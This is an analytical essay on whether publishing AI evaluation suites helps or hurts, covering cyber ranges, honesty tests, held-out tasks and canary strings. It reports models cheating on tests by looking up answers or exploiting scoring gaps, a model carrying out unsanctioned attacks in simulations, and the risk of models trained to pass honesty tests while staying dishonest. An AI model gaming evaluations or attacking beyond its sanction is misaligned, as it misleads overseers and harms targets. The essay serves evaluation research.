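In another online discussion, about a project to test whether models can do science, a commenter suspected that publishing a hard, meaningful benchmark advances AI more than publishing a good agent program for it. The commenter cited ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and said high scores on them had shown the whole field that OpenAI was right to let its models reason for longer. The commenter was unsure whether such benchmarks do more harm than good, and thought the answer depended heavily on whether the big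 labs already had internal benchmarks that were just as good.

Labs have internal tests, but the examples suggest that even good ones don't fully replace public suites. A lab can run its private test on a competitor's model only after the competitor makes the model available, and a private result doesn't persuade anyone outside the lab to change direction. Publishing would still help persuade people elsewhere to do so even if every lab had perfect internal benchmarks.

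The RFP survey shows how specialists in AI risk weighed these considerations in 2023, though 17 of the 47 people Cotra contacted didn't reply. Of the 30 who did, 16 had a positive first instinct and 11 felt torn, and only one leaned negative after thinking it over. Oliver Habryka leaned positive. He thought it would probably be fine for the programme to fund small fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million, but bad for it to fund a $5 million run that trained frontier models on a large variety of game environments. Frontier labs now do much the same with workplace environments, at far greater expense. The respondents were judging a plan to measure models, and some might answer differently about a suite that anyone can train on.

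### Little harm is not the same as a benefit

If the argument holds for a suite because every lab already has thousands of similar tasks, it removes a reason against publishing the suite but doesn't give a reason to publish it. If labs learn nothing new from the suite, any benefit has to come from someone else learning from it and acting on what they learn.

Several critics doubt that anybody will act on evaluation results. A participant in the forum thread on expected value thought that benchmarks would do good only if they contributed to a slowdown or a change of policy. This person thought that no evaluation result would ever cause alarm, and that only an obvious shift in capabilities or an accident affecting the general public would. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only alongside regulations that don't exist, and that they take effort away from getting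 such regulations passed.

Nate Soares, who answered "No idea" in Cotra's survey, thought evaluations had a good chance of creating a false sense of security by missing the real problems. He also doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding if an evaluation revealed a dangerous capability. Christiano and Kokotajlo are more hopeful that better information will lead to better decisions, and Kokotajlo calls this a bet.

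A group that spends $1 million on a suite of 500 good tasks also gives up the other safety work that money could have funded. Cotra told her respondents to ignore this tradeoff, but Kokotajlo, one of the most positive of them, raised it anyway. He estimated about a 50% chance that she had something better to do with her time.

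## Which suites are hardest to replace, and how does the form of release matter?

How easily a lab can replace a suite depends mostly on whether vendors sell similar tasks, how well the lab's own staff know the subject, and how much it costs to grade an attempt. Dozens of vendors sell tasks that involve repairing code repositories, but a lab might struggle to find one that sells tests of whether a model admits to being an AI. A suite that is hard to replace might still add little to a model's capabilities, since vendors may skip tasks that do little to make agents more useful.

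The table gives rough judgements for a frontier lab:

| Kind of suite | Commercial demand | Labs' own expertise | Cost of grading | Likely capability gain from one more suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and office work | Very high | High for software, lower for other professions | Low for software, high for office work | Small |
| AI research and engineering | Moderate | Very high | Low, apart from computing | Small |
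| Cybersecurity | Moderate, mostly for testing | Fairly high | Low once the simulated network exists | Uncertain |
| Conduct, such as honesty | Little sign of any | High | Low for simple questions, high for long tasks | Very small |

### Software and office work

In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some hidden from the model. Adamczewski, Owen and Rein released 22 of the 25 target programs. Each comes in six programming languages, which makes 132 public tasks.

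A lab could easily copy MirrorCode's method, because the original program supplies the right answers. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's speculation that AI companies may already train on similar tasks, which would help explain why agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite. METR also suggests that agents may do better because MirrorCode's instructions are unusually precise and easy to check.

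The largest MirrorCode tasks would be expensive to train on. Epoch AI allows each attempt up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, an attempt that used all the tokens would cost $10,000, and a group of eight would cost $80,000. Most attempts presumably use much less, but computing is still likely to be a lab's main expense for tasks this long, and a free suite doesn't reduce it.

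Office work is harder to grade, but Mercor and its competitors already sell expert-written rubrics for law, banking and consulting. To replace a public suite in one of those fields, a frontier lab would mainly need time.

### AI research and engineering

METR's RE-Bench is a small set of AI research problems, each of which takes a person at least eight hours, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. All five of the RE-Bench tasks in the suite that METR was using in early 2026 are public. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives success rates for two versions of Claude on the four that the older version hadn't mastered:

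| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT chat RL | 0% | 100% |
| Rust code contests | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 would learn little from pass-or-fail training on these tasks. A lab could raise the pass mark, since the tasks are optimisation problems and a better solution is usually possible. But a frontier lab also has its own versions. METR points to similar AI research tasks in Anthropic's model card for Opus 4.6, on which the model also did very well.

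Smaller developers would find RE-Bench harder to replace than frontier labs would, because many of the people who could write such tasks work at those labs. So a public suite of AI research tasks probably gives frontier labs little training material they lack, although its scores might still draw more effort towards automating AI research.

### Cybersecurity

*AgentCyberRange*, released openly in June 2026, measures how far agents can get in simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. The paper reports tests of six frontier systems and argues that a lack of open, reproducible ranges had limited this kind of evaluation.

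Paying customers have more choice. SpecterOps' sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* describes a Hack The Box product that tests AI agents alongside human operators. The security company Irregular has its own suite, FrontierCyber, and publishes scores from it, as in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). These companies advertise their ranges for testing, which doesn't prove that labs buy ranges for training, but a lab could use one for both.

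The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is one of SpecterOps' customers. Many of its smaller tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a hidden string. These are very easy to grade, because software only has to compare two strings. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute commissioned its own challenges before it began adapting public ones, because it thought it knew more than the designers of public challenges about the risks it wanted to study. A buyer with specific needs may therefore find existing tasks poor substitutes and have to wait for custom ones.

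Cybersecurity suites also become outdated quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A lab that can get recent material can replace an old suite with a more useful one.

Developers of open-weight models may gain more than frontier labs from a free cyber range. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's comparison doesn't show that public suites helped narrow the gap, but a publisher worried about the spread of hacking agents might still withhold a range to avoid helping those developers.

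### Honesty and other conduct

AISI introduced RealityTest in June 2026 to measure whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. Its questions are based on how real users probe an AI's identity, in five languages and in both text and speech.

RealityTest may be hard to replace as an independent measurement. Little public evidence suggests that anyone sells similar tests to labs. A lab's own staff could write similar questions, but they would need to collect realistic ones in several languages, and outsiders might not trust a lab's own test of its model's honesty.

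That doesn't make it risky to publish. A model trained on RealityTest might learn to admit that it is an AI, which wouldn't make it better at programming or research. The main danger is that a lab could train its model to pass while the model remained dishonest in situations the test doesn't cover. Keeping some questions private would protect the test, but it would do almost nothing to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

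Some tests of conduct do contain difficult technical work. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. To observe such behaviour, an evaluator needs a simulation in which an agent can attack something. If the evaluator published the simulation, a developer could change the grader to reward the attacks, so deciding whether to publish it would be much like deciding whether to publish a cyber range.

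Longer tasks are also harder to grade. A judging model can easily tell whether a chatbot admitted to being an AI, but to decide whether an agent gave an honest account of six hours' work, it would have to compare the account with everything the agent did.

### Ways to release a suite

A publisher can combine several of these options:

| Form of release | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
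| Full publication | Anyone can inspect the tasks and repeat the results | Control over training, and eventually a trustworthy test |
| Public examples with held-out tasks | A private check, while outsiders can still study the examples | Full outside checking of the score |
| Access for vetted researchers | Some independent checking | Open access, and staff time to choose and supervise the researchers |
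| Published scores only | Secrecy of the tasks and graders | Nearly all outside checking and reuse |
| Licence terms against training | The benefits of full publication | Any practical way to see whether labs comply |
| Marker strings | An easy way for willing developers to filter out the tasks | Any protection against deliberate training |

Full publication is the most useful option for other researchers, but it can distort scores, especially on hard tasks. SWE-bench Verified was already no longer a useful test of frontier models when *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks that models had probably seen. The scores of all ten leading entries then fell by more than 20% in relative terms on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, and by less than 10% on shorter tasks.

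Partial release still allows a good deal of outside research. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated the length of tasks that models can complete without first writing out their reasoning. One of its sources was the public part of HCAST, METR's suite of tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR has released 11 of HCAST's 78 task families, with estimates of how long each task takes a person.

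The held-out tasks also let a publisher check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends choosing at random which tasks to withhold. If the two sets are equally difficult on average, a much higher score on the public set suggests that the model has seen it.

METR's experience shows why it matters whether public tasks are selected at random. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. About 15% of the tasks behind it are public. Leaving those out changed most models' time horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Opus 4.6 may have trained on the public tasks, but the public set also includes every RE-Bench task and so contains an unusually large share of optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is particularly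 good at. METR thinks the drop probably reflects the influence of a few tasks.

Withholding a task doesn't necessarily hide the idea behind it. HCAST's paper describes every task, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that a lab could use those descriptions to order similar tasks from Scale, Mercor or Surge. A publisher that wants to avoid suggesting new skills to labs would have to withhold the descriptions too, which would make the scores much harder to interpret.

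The answers may also be online already. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that METR labels tasks by how private they are. Some are completely private, while others adapt problems that already had public solutions. Transformer puts the share with public solutions at about 34% of HCAST and says these are almost certainly in frontier models' training data. METR counted fewer in the version it used in early 2026, 28 of 157 tasks (about 18%).

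*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five ways a test can become contaminated, and finds that a private held-out set addresses only one. An agent might still look up an answer during the test, for instance, and a publisher can't rule that out when it releases the suite. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's test records for successes that depended on cheating. Models had found answers in at least 0.3% of attempts at Cybench and 0.1% at SWE-bench Verified, both public suites.

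The highest rate was on the centre's private version of the CVE-Bench benchmark, where models succeeded in at least 4.8% of attempts by exploiting a gap in the scoring. Keeping a test private doesn't fix a weak grader, and it leaves fewer people able to find the fault.

Giving selected researchers access to the withheld tasks would allow some outside checking. *Excess Separability* suggests supplying them on request to people who agree not to share them. The publisher would have to decide who qualifies, and a single leak could put the tasks in the next model's training data.

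If a publisher releases only scores, labs can't train on the tasks or run the test after every change to a model. They can still compete for a higher score, and may build their own imitation of the test to do so.

### Policies of three evaluators

METR keeps most of its tasks private and publishes its results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. METR uses a small set of development tasks to adjust the software around the agent, then measures performance on a separate, larger set.

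Private tasks need protection during testing, because the evaluator has to send them to the company running the model. For open models, METR uses only hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. This protects the tasks from accidental exposure, but they can still become too easy as models improve. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

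AISI is more secretive about its tests. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and aims to publish only some of its findings. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published later that year, adds that evaluators need guarantees that companies won't log their tests. AISI also wants to work out with companies how much to disclose so that people can trust the results without seeing the full method.

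AISI shares its tools much more freely. Inspect, its software for running evaluations, is open source, and a companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations, mostly versions of open benchmarks. In June 2026 AISI also published a guide to the rest of its evaluation infrastructure, including the code it could release. Other groups can use these to build a similar testing system without access to AISI's most sensitive tasks. Apollo Research, another evaluator, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial.

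SecureBio, which studies biological risks, promises to disclose which evaluations it ran, the tools and settings it used, and the results. The developer sees each report first and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but SecureBio keeps control of the analysis. Readers can learn a lot about these evaluations without being able to run them.

### Do developers respect licence terms and markers?

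METR's public tasks come with a request not to train on them. After Opus 4.6's unusual result, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on any of them, and Anthropic said it hadn't. METR's simple checks also suggested that the model hadn't memorised the RE-Bench material.

This is encouraging, but it covers one company and 34 tasks. A formal licence would give the publisher a stronger legal position than a request, but violations would still be hard to detect because labs don't publish their training data. A lab could also obey the terms and buy very similar tasks from a vendor. A ban on training may therefore protect the test's validity more than it limits what a frontier lab's models learn.

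A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that a publisher puts in every file of a benchmark so that developers can discard any document containing it before they train a model. BIG-bench introduced the idea in 2022, and several later benchmarks also use one, but *Excess Separability* points out that four widely used benchmarks (ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU) have no marker.

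The evidence that developers filter training data by markers is weak. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can all reproduce BIG-bench's marker, so they were presumably trained on text that contained it. That text may not have included the test questions, because people also put the marker in blog posts about evaluation. The Claude results are puzzling because Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters by markers.

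Google deliberately uses a different method, which removes documents that contain the text of benchmark questions. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers this stronger than filtering by markers, because it also catches questions copied without the marker, but would prefer to use both. The post's author thinks Google's method is weaker, and that markers would easily remove other benchmark material that Google probably doesn't want either. Text matching also works only for benchmarks the developer knows about, whereas a shared marker can protect an obscure one.

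Both methods are meant to stop test material from getting into a model's general training text by accident. A marker won't stop a developer that downloads an agentic suite for reinforcement learning, because that developer has already decided to train on it.
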